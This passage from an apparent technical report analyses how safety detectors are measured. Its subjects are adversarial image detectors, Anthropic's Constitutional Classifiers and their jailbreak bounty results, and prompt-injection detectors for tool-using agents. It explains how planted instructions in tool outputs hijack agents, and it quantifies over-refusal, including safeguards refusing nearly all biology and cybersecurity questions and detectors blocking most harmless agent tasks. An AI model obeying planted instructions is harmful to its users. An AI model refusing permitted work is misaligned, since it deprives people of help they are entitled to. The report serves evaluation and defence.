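Tramèr replies that the theorem gives an explicit recipe, which needs no more training data than the original detector. The evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits the robustness of today's classifiers. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on attacked images can raise robust accuracy to 100% on the training images, but it stays far lower on new images. If more computing power wouldn't help, a slow classifier with record robustness is about as surprising as a fast one.

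He admits that he doesn't know whether this is true. Someone can accept a strong detection claim without accepting a breakthrough in ordinary classification if they believe that an exhaustive search during labelling could make classifiers much more robust. But no one had shown how to gain robustness that way, and the recipe uses its unlimited computing only after training, which limits how much the computing can help.

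Some support comes from certified systems, whose designers have proved a minimum level of robustness instead of testing it with attacks. A certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at 4 steps, and a certified system with a detector had 37% at 8 steps. In the next pair, the classifier had 33% at 8 steps and the system with a detector had 32% at 16. Both pairs roughly fit the factor of two. Tramèr warns that the comparison means less here, because unlimited computing clearly helps with certification.

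### Fourteen published claims

The table shows six of the 14 detectors in the 2022 version of Tramèr's survey. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Distances are either the largest change to any pixel or the total change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with full brightness as 1).

| Detector | Images | Distance | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
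|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | half the brightness range per pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 in total | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| Xu | ImageNet | 1.0 in total | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10 steps per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |

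The two exceptions are Roth's detector and one by Jha and colleagues. Some of the other 12 are narrow cases. For a detector by Yu and colleagues, the implied accuracy was 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier, which is hardly a breakthrough. The 14 also aren't a representative sample, because Tramèr needed papers whose figures he could convert. He couldn't have checked Tian and colleagues' detector, for example, because their paper reported only an AUROC, which he couldn't convert.

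Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Their authors could object that they never claimed to stop every possible attack within ε. Tramèr interprets the results as an estimate of the worst case, which seems fair for a paper that calls its detector robust but less fair for one that claims only to catch the attacks it lists.

The objection doesn't apply to papers that tested an aware attacker. Raghuram and colleagues reported a miss rate of at most 19% on CIFAR-10 against such an attacker, with an FPR of at most 20% and a clean error of 5%. These three rates add up to at most 44%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 56%, while the best classifier reached 10% at half the distance. Tramèr concluded that their attack was probably too weak.

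The problem with their MNIST result is visible without the theorem. The evaluation allowed a total change of 8.9, which is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often send a real picture of another digit. The detector should flag such pictures no more often than other clean images, at most 20% of the time, so it should miss at least 80% of them. The reported miss rate was 5% or less.

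### Using the check on a reported overall rate

Tramèr's check can give readers reason to doubt a low overall attack success rate without running an attack, but only if the paper also gives the FPR, the clean error and the distance. For example, the steganalysis claim is a 3% success rate for changes of up to 8 steps. If that figure is an SR@5, as Bryniarski and colleagues list it in their table, the implied robust accuracy at 4 steps is 92% minus the clean error. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 55% at a distance of only 1 step, so the claim implies a record unless the original classifier mislabels at least 37% of clean photographs.

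The same calculation would have raised no suspicion about the honeypot detector, even though the true SR@5 was 100%. With a clean error of 13%, an FPR of 5% and an overall rate of 2%, the implied robust accuracy is at least 80% at a distance of 2.5 steps, which implies a classifier with at least 80% at half that distance. Ordinary classifiers had already reached 85% at 2 steps, a larger distance.

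Roth's detector also passed the check, although attacks had already evaded it almost every time. Passing is therefore no evidence that a reported rate is right. This is partly because the estimate is only a lower limit on what a paper claims, and partly because a false claim can still be modest. When the allowed changes are small, classifiers without a detector do well enough that almost no claim would stand out.

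A failed check justifies asking for a stronger attack before believing the claimed rate. It doesn't prove the claim false or give an estimate of the true rate. The standard of comparison also changes as classifiers improve.

The theorem also requires a measure of distance between inputs in which two changes together can't move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. Tramèr notes that this excludes stickers or patches on an image if their size is measured as a number of adjacent pixels. An attacker who may write any text has no distance limit, so most attacks on language models have no ε to use in the theorem.

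## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: attack success and refusals on real traffic

When attackers can write any text, the measured success rate depends heavily on which prompts the testers collect and what they count as a success. Both choices affect the published figures for Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Despite their name, these are detectors in this report's terms, and Claude is the guarded model.

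*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original system. One detector scores the user's prompt. Another scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. Both are language models trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

### When a language model counts as fooled

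A language model's answer can be evasive, vague or complete, so testers have to decide how much harmful detail counts as a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues put each forbidden question to a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A language model used its answers to write a rubric listing the technical points that a useful answer would contain. A language model also scored each answer that an attack produced. An attack succeeded if its answer earned at least half the unrestricted Claude's average score.

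The attack success rate depends on the grader's threshold as well as the detector's, so it can change even if the detectors stay the same. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, and none contained a method that got all ten answers. When an answer needed only half the detail of the unrestricted model's, the methods in nine reports got answers to more than six questions, but when it needed the same detail, none got more than five.

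The grader also makes mistakes. Sharma and colleagues thought many answers scored high despite being much less useful than the unrestricted model's, because the rubric couldn't always separate general knowledge from usable instructions.

When an answer is cut off midway, the user may already have read something harmful, a problem that image detectors don't have. In a test on 10,000 answers to attack prompts, the system blocked 96.70%, but in 1.17% of attempts the text shown before the block was already harmful. The overall attack success rate is therefore at most about 4.5%, counting both these late blocks and the 3.3% of answers that were never blocked.

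### From 16% to 0.5%

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each part of the system contributes, using a random 10% of the prompts participants submitted in the bounty programme. An attack again counted as successful if the response reached half the detail of the unrestricted model's.

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with safety training | about 14% |
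| Safety training and prompt detector | 2% |
| Safety training, prompt detector and answer detector | 0.5% |

The classifier attack success rate is 14%, and the overall attack success rate is 0.5%. Even the model without safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts. The sample came from everything participants tried, including failures, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants often changed a question's meaning while trying to get it past the detectors.

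About 3.6% of the attacks that would have fooled Claude got past both detectors (0.5% / 14%), so the TPR on those attacks is about 96%. The prompt detector alone stopped about 86% of them, and the answer detector stopped three quarters of the rest.

Participants were attacking a system that already included a safety-trained model, so the small apparent effect of safety training, a drop from 16% to 14%, doesn't show how often that training stops someone who simply asks a forbidden question.

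The paper's automated test used a different denominator, counting only prompts that got a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. On these prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without detectors and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The 4.4% rate is about nine times the bounty sample's 0.5%, mostly because the prompts worked more often without detectors. The detectors let through 5.1% of otherwise successful attacks, compared with 3.6% in the bounty sample. The comparison is rough because the two tests also differed in topics, detectors and grading rules.

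The prototype reached 0.5%, but at the operating point that participants attacked, it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### What 1.74% and 0.38% measure

The same paper gives much lower refusal figures for two later systems. Both used an improved training method, but their constitutions differed.

| System | Forbidden topics | Refusals on Claude.ai | Attack success |
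|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | about 44% | 0.5% on the bounty sample |
| Improved method, same topics | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | about 1.74% | below 0.5% on the bounty sample |
| Improved method, narrower topics | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without detectors | 4.4% in the automated test |

The 0.5% and the 0.38% come from different systems, so together they don't describe any system that was built. The middle row has the best pair of figures, but the participants in that test wrote their prompts to attack the prototype, not the improved version.

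The paper calls the 1.74% a false-positive rate on production traffic. The 0.38% is the difference between two refusal rates measured on 5,000 random conversations, or 19 extra refusals. This difference excludes conversations that the detectors flagged but Claude would have refused anyway.

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic described this increase as not statistically significant. But a detector can only add refusals, so if both systems handled the same conversations, the detector caused the 19 extra refusals, apart from random variation in Claude's own answers. The remaining uncertainty would be how well 5,000 conversations represent all traffic. For a count of 19, a Poisson interval, the standard range for a count of rare and independent events, runs from 11.4 to 29.7, which would put the increase between 0.23 and 0.59 percentage points.

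An average over all traffic also doesn't show the large differences between users. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the detectors blocked another 3.4%. On two sets of exam questions, all known to be harmless, the FPR was 1.5% for the easier chemistry questions and 26.05% for the harder ones. A research chemist would be blocked far more often than the 0.38% average suggests.

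With two detectors, many pairs of thresholds give similar refusal rates. Sharma and colleagues tried different pairs, kept those that met their limits on refusals of harmless prompts, and chose the one that caught the most attacks. One limit was that the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Choosing a pair this way requires examples of attacks as well as harmless prompts, whereas Qin and colleagues could set their single threshold from clean images alone.

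### A cheap detector in front of an expensive one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a successor that judges each answer together with its prompt. It works in two stages:

- A probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers Claude computes internally anyway, scores every exchange at almost no cost.
- If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a larger detector, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

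For an escalated exchange, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × larger detector's score.

The system refuses the exchange only if this final score also passes a threshold. The probe's score and the larger detector's score are both log-odds, so zero means that the detector rates harmful and harmless as equally likely. A strongly negative score from the larger detector can cancel the probe's alarm. For example, if the probe scores 2 and the larger detector scores −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7.

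From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Only 0.05% of all traffic met the condition for refusal, or about 0.9% of what the probe escalated. Escalation only takes some extra computing, whereas few users would accept a detector that refused 5.5% of their requests.

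The refusal rate, the overall attack success rate and the system's TPR are all joint probabilities. The design's weakness is that attacks the probe misses never reach the larger detector. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks, the system's TPR can't exceed 95%, however good the larger detector is.

Multiplying the two detectors' separate rates would again be valid only if the detectors were independent. An earlier version used a small language model instead of the probe, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The researchers had set the larger detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. If the two were independent, the system would refuse 0.01% of traffic, but it refused 0.036%. The comparison is loose because the 10% and 0.1% come from different traffic, but the detectors probably raise false alarms on many of the same exchanges.

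### When one flag is enough

The 2025 system used the opposite rule, under which a flag from either detector blocked the exchange. Suppose detector A flags a share a of some set of inputs, and detector B flags a share b. Then

- if both must flag, the combined rate is a × P(B flags, given that A flags), which lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)
- if either is enough, the combined rate is a + (1 − a) × P(B flags, given that A doesn't), which lies between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b).

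These formulas give the TPR when the inputs are attacked and the FPR when they are clean. For two detectors that each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the results are:

| Rule | TPR, possible range | TPR if independent | FPR, possible range | FPR if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 80% to 90% | 81% | 0% to 5% | 0.25% |
| Either is enough | 90% to 100% | 99% | 5% to 10% | 9.75% |

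At the same thresholds, a system that requires both detectors to flag an input can't have a higher detection rate or false-positive rate than either detector alone, and a system that accepts a flag from either can't have a lower one. A designer can then adjust the thresholds to recover some of the detections lost under the first rule or remove some of the false positives added under the second.

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that counts an attack as detected if it flags either the prompt or the answer. When the system guarded the open language model ChatGLM3-6B, the prompt check caught 93.1% of attack prompts and the whole system caught 93.9%. The answer check added only 0.8 percentage points, catching about 12% of the attacks the prompt check missed.

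Those rates cover all attack prompts, including the ones that didn't work. Chang and colleagues also tested only the prompts that had produced harmful answers from the guarded model. The prompt check missed 13.7% of these, and the answer check caught 15.9% of the misses, so the detection rate was

1 − 0.137 × (1 − 0.159) = 88.5%.

The system thus missed 6.1% of all attacks but 11.5% of the successful ones. The paper also reports that 4.9% of 1,440 attack prompts passed the prompt check and produced a harmful answer. The overall attack success rate is about 4.1% if the answer check stops 15.9% of those, or 4.9% if that figure already takes the answer check into account. Both rates are below 6.1% because some undetected prompts didn't produce a harmful answer.

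The formulas can also help find errors. For the comparison detector Llama Guard 4 and the guarded model GPT-3.5-turbo, the paper lists a detection rate of 69.4% for the prompt check and 69.1% for the whole system. If either flag is enough and both rates come from the same run, the whole system's rate can't be lower than the prompt check's, so the figures probably come from different runs, or one is a misprint.

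GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 caught 72.0% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B. The paper ranks the systems mainly by detection rate and by a score that combines missed attacks and false positives, but Llama Guard 4 might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold. ChatGPT also wrote the harmless prompts, which may be tidier than what real users type.

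### From successful prompts to serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues reported their bounty results as the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query participants submitted, not as the share of prompts that succeeded. An attack method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the unrestricted model's detail.

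The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries measures how hard it is to find a method that works, not the share of attacks that succeed. Someone who found such a method could reuse it, perhaps with success almost every time, until Anthropic fixed the problem.

The paper gives rates per thousand queries. The next table lists them per million, which is easier to read, with 95% Poisson intervals.

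| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer detectors | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One detector for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

For a count of 13, the interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2. If the average were 6.9, there would be a 2.5% chance of 13 or more events, and if it were 22.2, there would be a 2.5% chance of 13 or fewer. For a count of 2, the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.2. The last column shows these limits divided by the number of queries.

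Anthropic said in its post that judging whole exchanges had cut successful attempts by more than half. The observed rate did fall by that much, from 18.7 to 8.8, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. The two intervals overlap almost completely, though intervals can overlap even when the rates really differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. The older system received 75% of the queries, so if both systems had the same underlying rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 75% chance of being found in the older one. The chance of finding 13 or more there would be about 25%.

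All three newer systems judge whole exchanges, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the older system had the same underlying rate, it would have 13 or more of the 21 total vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. Pooling the newer systems gives better evidence, although they are quite different from one another.

These intervals understate the real uncertainty. A Poisson interval assumes independent events, but participants sent long runs of related queries, and a skilled participant may find several vulnerabilities. The guarded model also changed between tests, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards partway through the series.

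The query count also depends partly on the detectors, because it includes only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This filter was meant to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter detector puts more participants above the 5% threshold, which adds queries to the denominator and lowers the rate even if the number of vulnerabilities found stays the same.

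Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover, and it didn't get the system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got all eight answers from the two-stage system that had no probe, either. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the bounty results depended on who was attacking.

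### Refusals on unlabelled traffic

Anthropic's post describes the final system's 0.05% as its refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all production queries. Production traffic arrives without labels, and some of the refused queries may be real attacks. If a share π of the traffic is attacked, then

refusal rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Suppose the TPR is 95%. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, a refusal rate of 0.05% implies an FPR of about 0.04%. If five in 10,000 are attacks, the FPR is 0.0025%, and about 95% of refusals are correct. The FPR can't exceed the refusal rate if the detector flags attacks at least as often as clean inputs, but it could be much lower.

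The difference between the refusal rate and the FPR hardly matters for the prototype. Even if 1% of its traffic had been attacks and it had caught them all, a refusal rate of 44% would mean an FPR of 43.4%. The difference matters more as refusals become rarer, because attacks can then make up a larger share of them. Reading a random sample of a few hundred refused exchanges would give a good estimate of the FPR. Estimating the TPR would also require finding the attacks that the system let through.

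The final 2026 system refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% of production traffic refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which has separate prompt and answer detectors. The post reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% for the 2025 system, but that comparison is less close because the 0.38% is an increase in refusals rather than a total. It was also measured on conversations rather than queries, with a system that covered chemical weapons. The single detector for whole exchanges refused 0.038% and the two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, both less than the final system. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs about one fortieth of the computing of the single detector.

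The researchers set the single detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused only 0.038% of production traffic. Neither set has labels, so the lower rate could mean fewer false alarms, fewer attacks or both. If a 0.1% refusal rate was acceptable in production, a lower threshold could have let the detector catch more attacks. The refusal rate can also rise on new traffic.

### Newer figures from Claude Fable 5

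Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with safeguards that cover more topics, including offensive cybersecurity and biology. They can pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. The software company Kilo reports that Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Anthropic retrained the safeguards before relaunching the model on 1 July.

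The 5% rate is per session and the 0.05% rate is per query, so they are not directly comparable. If a session had 20 queries and flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of sessions. The wider range of topics presumably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Anthropic also acknowledged in its documentation that it had tuned these safeguards first for robustness, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

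Refusal rates were far higher on specialised tests. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a refusal rate of about 35% on a test of long tasks for software agents. The testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Yet a help page from Anthropic lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The retraining and the definition of a false positive may each explain some of this. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company released Fable 5 with the fallback on every topic related to biology. If a false positive means a flag on something unrelated to biology, a detector could flag every harmless biology question and still have a false-positive rate near zero.

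## Prompt-injection detectors in software agents: blocked tasks and missed attacks

Anthropic's classifiers screen what users write and what the model answers, but a software agent also reads text from third parties. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email search or a bank transfer. Each call returns a tool output, which the model reads before its next step. Someone who can write an email, a product review or a calendar entry can therefore plant instructions in a tool output, which is called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the tool output as one stream of text and has no reliable way to distinguish which parts are instructions.

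The usual detector is a small classifier that scores every tool output before the agent reads it. If the classifier flags an output, the system withholds it or stops the task. The guarded model here is the agent. An attacked input is a tool output that contains planted text, and the agent is fooled when it carries out the planted instruction.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

In October 2026, Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three public benchmarks in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates office work, messaging, banking and travel booking. Tau-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code into which researchers insert instructions, rather than agents' tool outputs. Designers of detectors often report their scores on BIPIA.

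AgentDojo and tau-bench come with a correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls with no language model and no attack, so every output was certain to be clean. The calls produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 tau-bench tasks.

To get attacked outputs, Liu planted AgentDojo's own attack texts in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as attacked if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the planted text was unreliable because AgentDojo reformats long passages. For one of the attacks, the search labelled every output as benign. Because tau-bench has no attacks, Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

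The table shows five contrasting detectors. The FPRs are for clean outputs at each detector's default threshold. The TPRs are for a threshold adjusted to give a 1% FPR on each benchmark, so the FPRs and TPRs describe different operating points.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, tau-bench | TPR at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | TPR at 1% FPR, tau-bench | TPR at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
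| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard catches nearly every attack on BIPIA and almost none on AgentDojo. Its false alarms include a banking tool's reply containing only "Password updated", which it gave the highest possible score. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms.

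A detector's behaviour on ordinary prose does not reliably predict its behaviour on tool outputs, which are mostly records and lists. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

### How the 1% threshold works out

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the attacked AgentDojo outputs and wrongly flagged 20.0% of the benign ones. Its AUROC was 0.83. When Liu raised the threshold to bring the false positive rate down to 1%, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.82, but at the same false positive rate it caught 0.5% of attacks, fewer than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

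Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used to measure the FPR, which the paper acknowledges favours the detectors. The detectors may have a further advantage on AgentDojo because, judging by the published counts, the 585 benign outputs in that test appear to be only 195 distinct outputs, each counted once for each of three attack texts. If so, an FPR of 1% amounts to one or two distinct false alarms.

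The other 144 of the 339 outputs have room for planted text, and the test includes them only in their attacked form. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 100 of the 339 outputs when all of them were clean, but only 39 of the 195 without room for planted text. The other 61 must have been among the 144, which means PIGuard flagged 42% of those outputs when they contained no attack. A threshold that flags 1% of the 195 might therefore flag considerably more of the clean outputs that a working agent reads.

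Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and asked whether each tool output tried to make the assistant do something else. At an FPR of 1%, these judges caught 57.4% and 55.3% of attacks on AgentDojo, and 54.3% and 78.3% on tau-bench. The 95% interval for the 55.3% figure is wide, from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few clean outputs with high scores determine the threshold.

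### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

Users care about finished tasks, and one task usually involves several tool outputs. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its clean outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs, which blocked 69.1% of tasks.

If a task has n outputs and the detector flags each one independently with probability f, then

P(task blocked) = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

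AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 outputs. For ProtectAI v2, with f = 0.301, the formula gives about 71%, close to the measured figure. For PIGuard, with f = 0.295, it also gives about 71%, but the measured rate was 59.8%. PIGuard's 100 false alarms occurred in 58 tasks, while the 102 from ProtectAI v2 occurred in 67. Two detectors with almost the same FPR can therefore block quite different numbers of tasks.

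The formula can give too high a figure when false alarms cluster in the same tasks or when tasks vary in length. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but the formula would give 30% for the short tasks and 88% for the long ones, or 59% overall.

By the same formula, a detector with an FPR of 1% blocks about 3.5% of tasks with 3.5 outputs, but 39% of tasks with 50 outputs. To block only 1% of those longer tasks, it would need an FPR of about 0.02%, which is too low to measure on 339 outputs. Even Horizon-Labs, with no false alarms in 339 outputs, could have a true FPR of about 1%.

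### Rankings that don't carry over

Liu compared the benchmarks using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What Liu ranked | Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | AgentDojo and tau-bench | 0.28 |
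| TPR at 1% FPR | BIPIA and tau-bench | 0.31 |
| FPR at the default threshold | AgentDojo and tau-bench | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.28 means that the two agent benchmarks rank a pair of detectors in the same order about 64% of the time. None of the three correlations for TPR is statistically significant, although fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The correlation for FPR is significant, so a detector's false alarm rate on one kind of tool output gives some indication of its rate on another. Prismor is an exception, with an FPR seven times as high on tau-bench as on AgentDojo.

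Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu scored it only on attack texts from the half of BIPIA reserved for testing, none of which appear in the training set. But both halves come from the same source, and researchers insert their attack texts into the same kinds of emails and tables, so PIGuard still had an advantage.

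PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool output. On tau-bench, it caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on these instructions showed no benefit in this comparison, though with only nine unfamiliar instructions, it could miss a modest one.

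Horizon-Labs trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu searched the five relevant sources for text from any of the benchmarks and found none, but the search could find only exact copies.

Training on agent data doesn't fully explain the detection rates. Sheltron, a detector also trained on such data, caught 95.2% of attacks on tau-bench but only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation doesn't mention agent data, caught more than half of the attacks on both benchmarks. Liu's explanation is plausible but rests on few cases, because only two of the fifteen detectors have training data public enough to audit.

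Detection rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Every AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes instructions to do a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%. The 82.2% for Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo therefore does not measure performance on attacks of that kind.

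### What the agent would have done

Liu replayed tool calls without an agent, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent would have obeyed the planted instructions, and it gives no overall attack success rate. The miss rate sets only an upper limit. At an FPR of 1%, Horizon-Labs missed 17.8% of the attacked AgentDojo outputs, so at most that share could both get past it and fool an agent. The true figure is far lower if the agent ignores most planted instructions.

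That limit also applies only to the attacks tested. None of them was designed to account for a detector, so Liu describes the measured TPRs as upper bounds.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran an agent that paired the language model GPT-4o with the detector ProtectAI v2 and aborted the task whenever the detector flagged a tool output. Across 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, the attack success rate fell to about 8%. The paper gives two figures for the same attack without a detector, 47.7% and 57.7%. The system therefore stopped about 83% or 86% of the attacks that would have worked, depending on which figure is used.

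Some attacks may fail without being detected, because a false alarm on a clean output can abort the task before the agent reaches the planted text. In this design, a high false positive rate (FPR) therefore also lowers the attack success rate.

The agent completed the user's task correctly in 50.0% of attacked cases without the detector and 21.1% with it. Even a perfect detector would cause some of this drop, because correctly flagging an attack also ends the task. But Debenedetti and colleagues judged that the detector had too many false positives, which is consistent with Liu's replay, where it blocked 69.1% of clean tasks. Another defence, which limits the agent in advance to the tools its task requires, cut attack success to 7.5%, and the agent completed 56.3% of attacked tasks.

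### Watching what the agent does

A detector can check the tool calls an agent makes instead of scoring the text it reads. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds decoy tools and fake passwords that no legitimate task needs, along with lists of approved values such as known bank accounts. Its detector raises an alarm if the agent uses a decoy or a value that isn't on the approved lists.

They ran 512 attacks on each of four models in AgentDojo's environments. For GPT-4o-mini, the published rates imply these approximate counts:

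| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fooled | 117 | 12 | 129 |
| Agent not fooled | 65 | 318 | 383 |
| Total | 182 | 330 | 512 |

The detector flags 35.6% of all attacks (its TPR) but 90.7% of successful ones. Only 12 of the 512 attacks both fool the agent and go undetected, for an overall attack success rate of 2.3%. Multiplying the agent's attack success rate of 25.2% by the detector's overall miss rate of 64.4% would give 16.2%, about seven times the actual rate. That calculation assumes the two rates are independent, but this detector reacts mainly when the agent has already obeyed the injected instructions. On GPT-5-mini, it flagged all 125 successful attacks.

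However, elsewhere in the paper Rassul and Rashid report attack success rates without a defence of 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.0% for GPT-5-mini, again over 512 runs. Those rates don't match 129 and 125 successes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If GPT-5-mini resisted every attack, the detector had no successful attacks to catch.

The detector raised no false alarms in 485 runs without an attack. Each run was a whole task, so this rate is comparable to Liu's share of blocked tasks, not to a false positive rate per output. Rassul and Rashid give a 95% interval of 0% to 0.79% for the false alarm rate. Their interval treats the runs as independent, but the runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each. Counting each task once would raise the upper limit to about 3.8%.

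The paper measures false alarms only with GPT-4o-mini, and the result depends on how complete the approved lists are. For example, a user could trigger an alarm by paying a new supplier who isn't on a list. The paper also doesn't report how many tasks the agent completed with the detector running.

Rassul and Rashid also tested attacks that they wrote by hand with the detector in mind. None fooled GPT-5-mini, and the detector caught all 43 that fooled GPT-4o-mini. It missed 5 of the 17 that fooled Llama 3.3 and 2 of the 24 that fooled DeepSeek-V3, so the overall attack success rates were about 1.2% and 0.5%. An automated search might find more successful attacks.

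### When the scoring inflates attack success

An agent's measured attack success rate can change a great deal with the definition of success. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful if the agent used a tool the attacker wanted. It fell to 1.2% when the agent also had to use the attacker's particular details, such as the address to send data to. The first definition counts an email that the user asked for as a successful attack if the attacker also wanted the agent to use the email tool.

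Shaw also found that 39 of the 43 planted texts in an existing benchmark never reached the agent. They still counted as attacks, so a low success rate on them would have looked like resistance.

With both problems corrected, Shaw measured attack success and failed tasks together for gpt-5.6-terra. Without a defence, one of 43 attacks succeeded, and the agent failed to use all the tools it needed in 4 of 52 benign tasks. When a second language model reviewed each tool call, the number of successful attacks stayed at one and the number of failed tasks rose to 6. The test can't establish whether the reviewer helps because so few attacks succeeded. The 95% interval for one success in 43 is 0.4% to 12.1%.

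The reviewer blocked 6% of legitimate calls. At about 3.9 calls per task, about 21% of tasks would contain a blocked call if the reviewer's errors were independent. But the share of benign tasks that failed rose by only 4 percentage points. This gap suggests that an agent can often finish a task despite a blocked call, although some of the blocked calls came from the attack runs and the rise reflects just two extra failures. Liu's figures for blocked tasks may therefore overstate the harm in systems that withhold one output and let the agent continue.

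### Attack success in a 2026 system card

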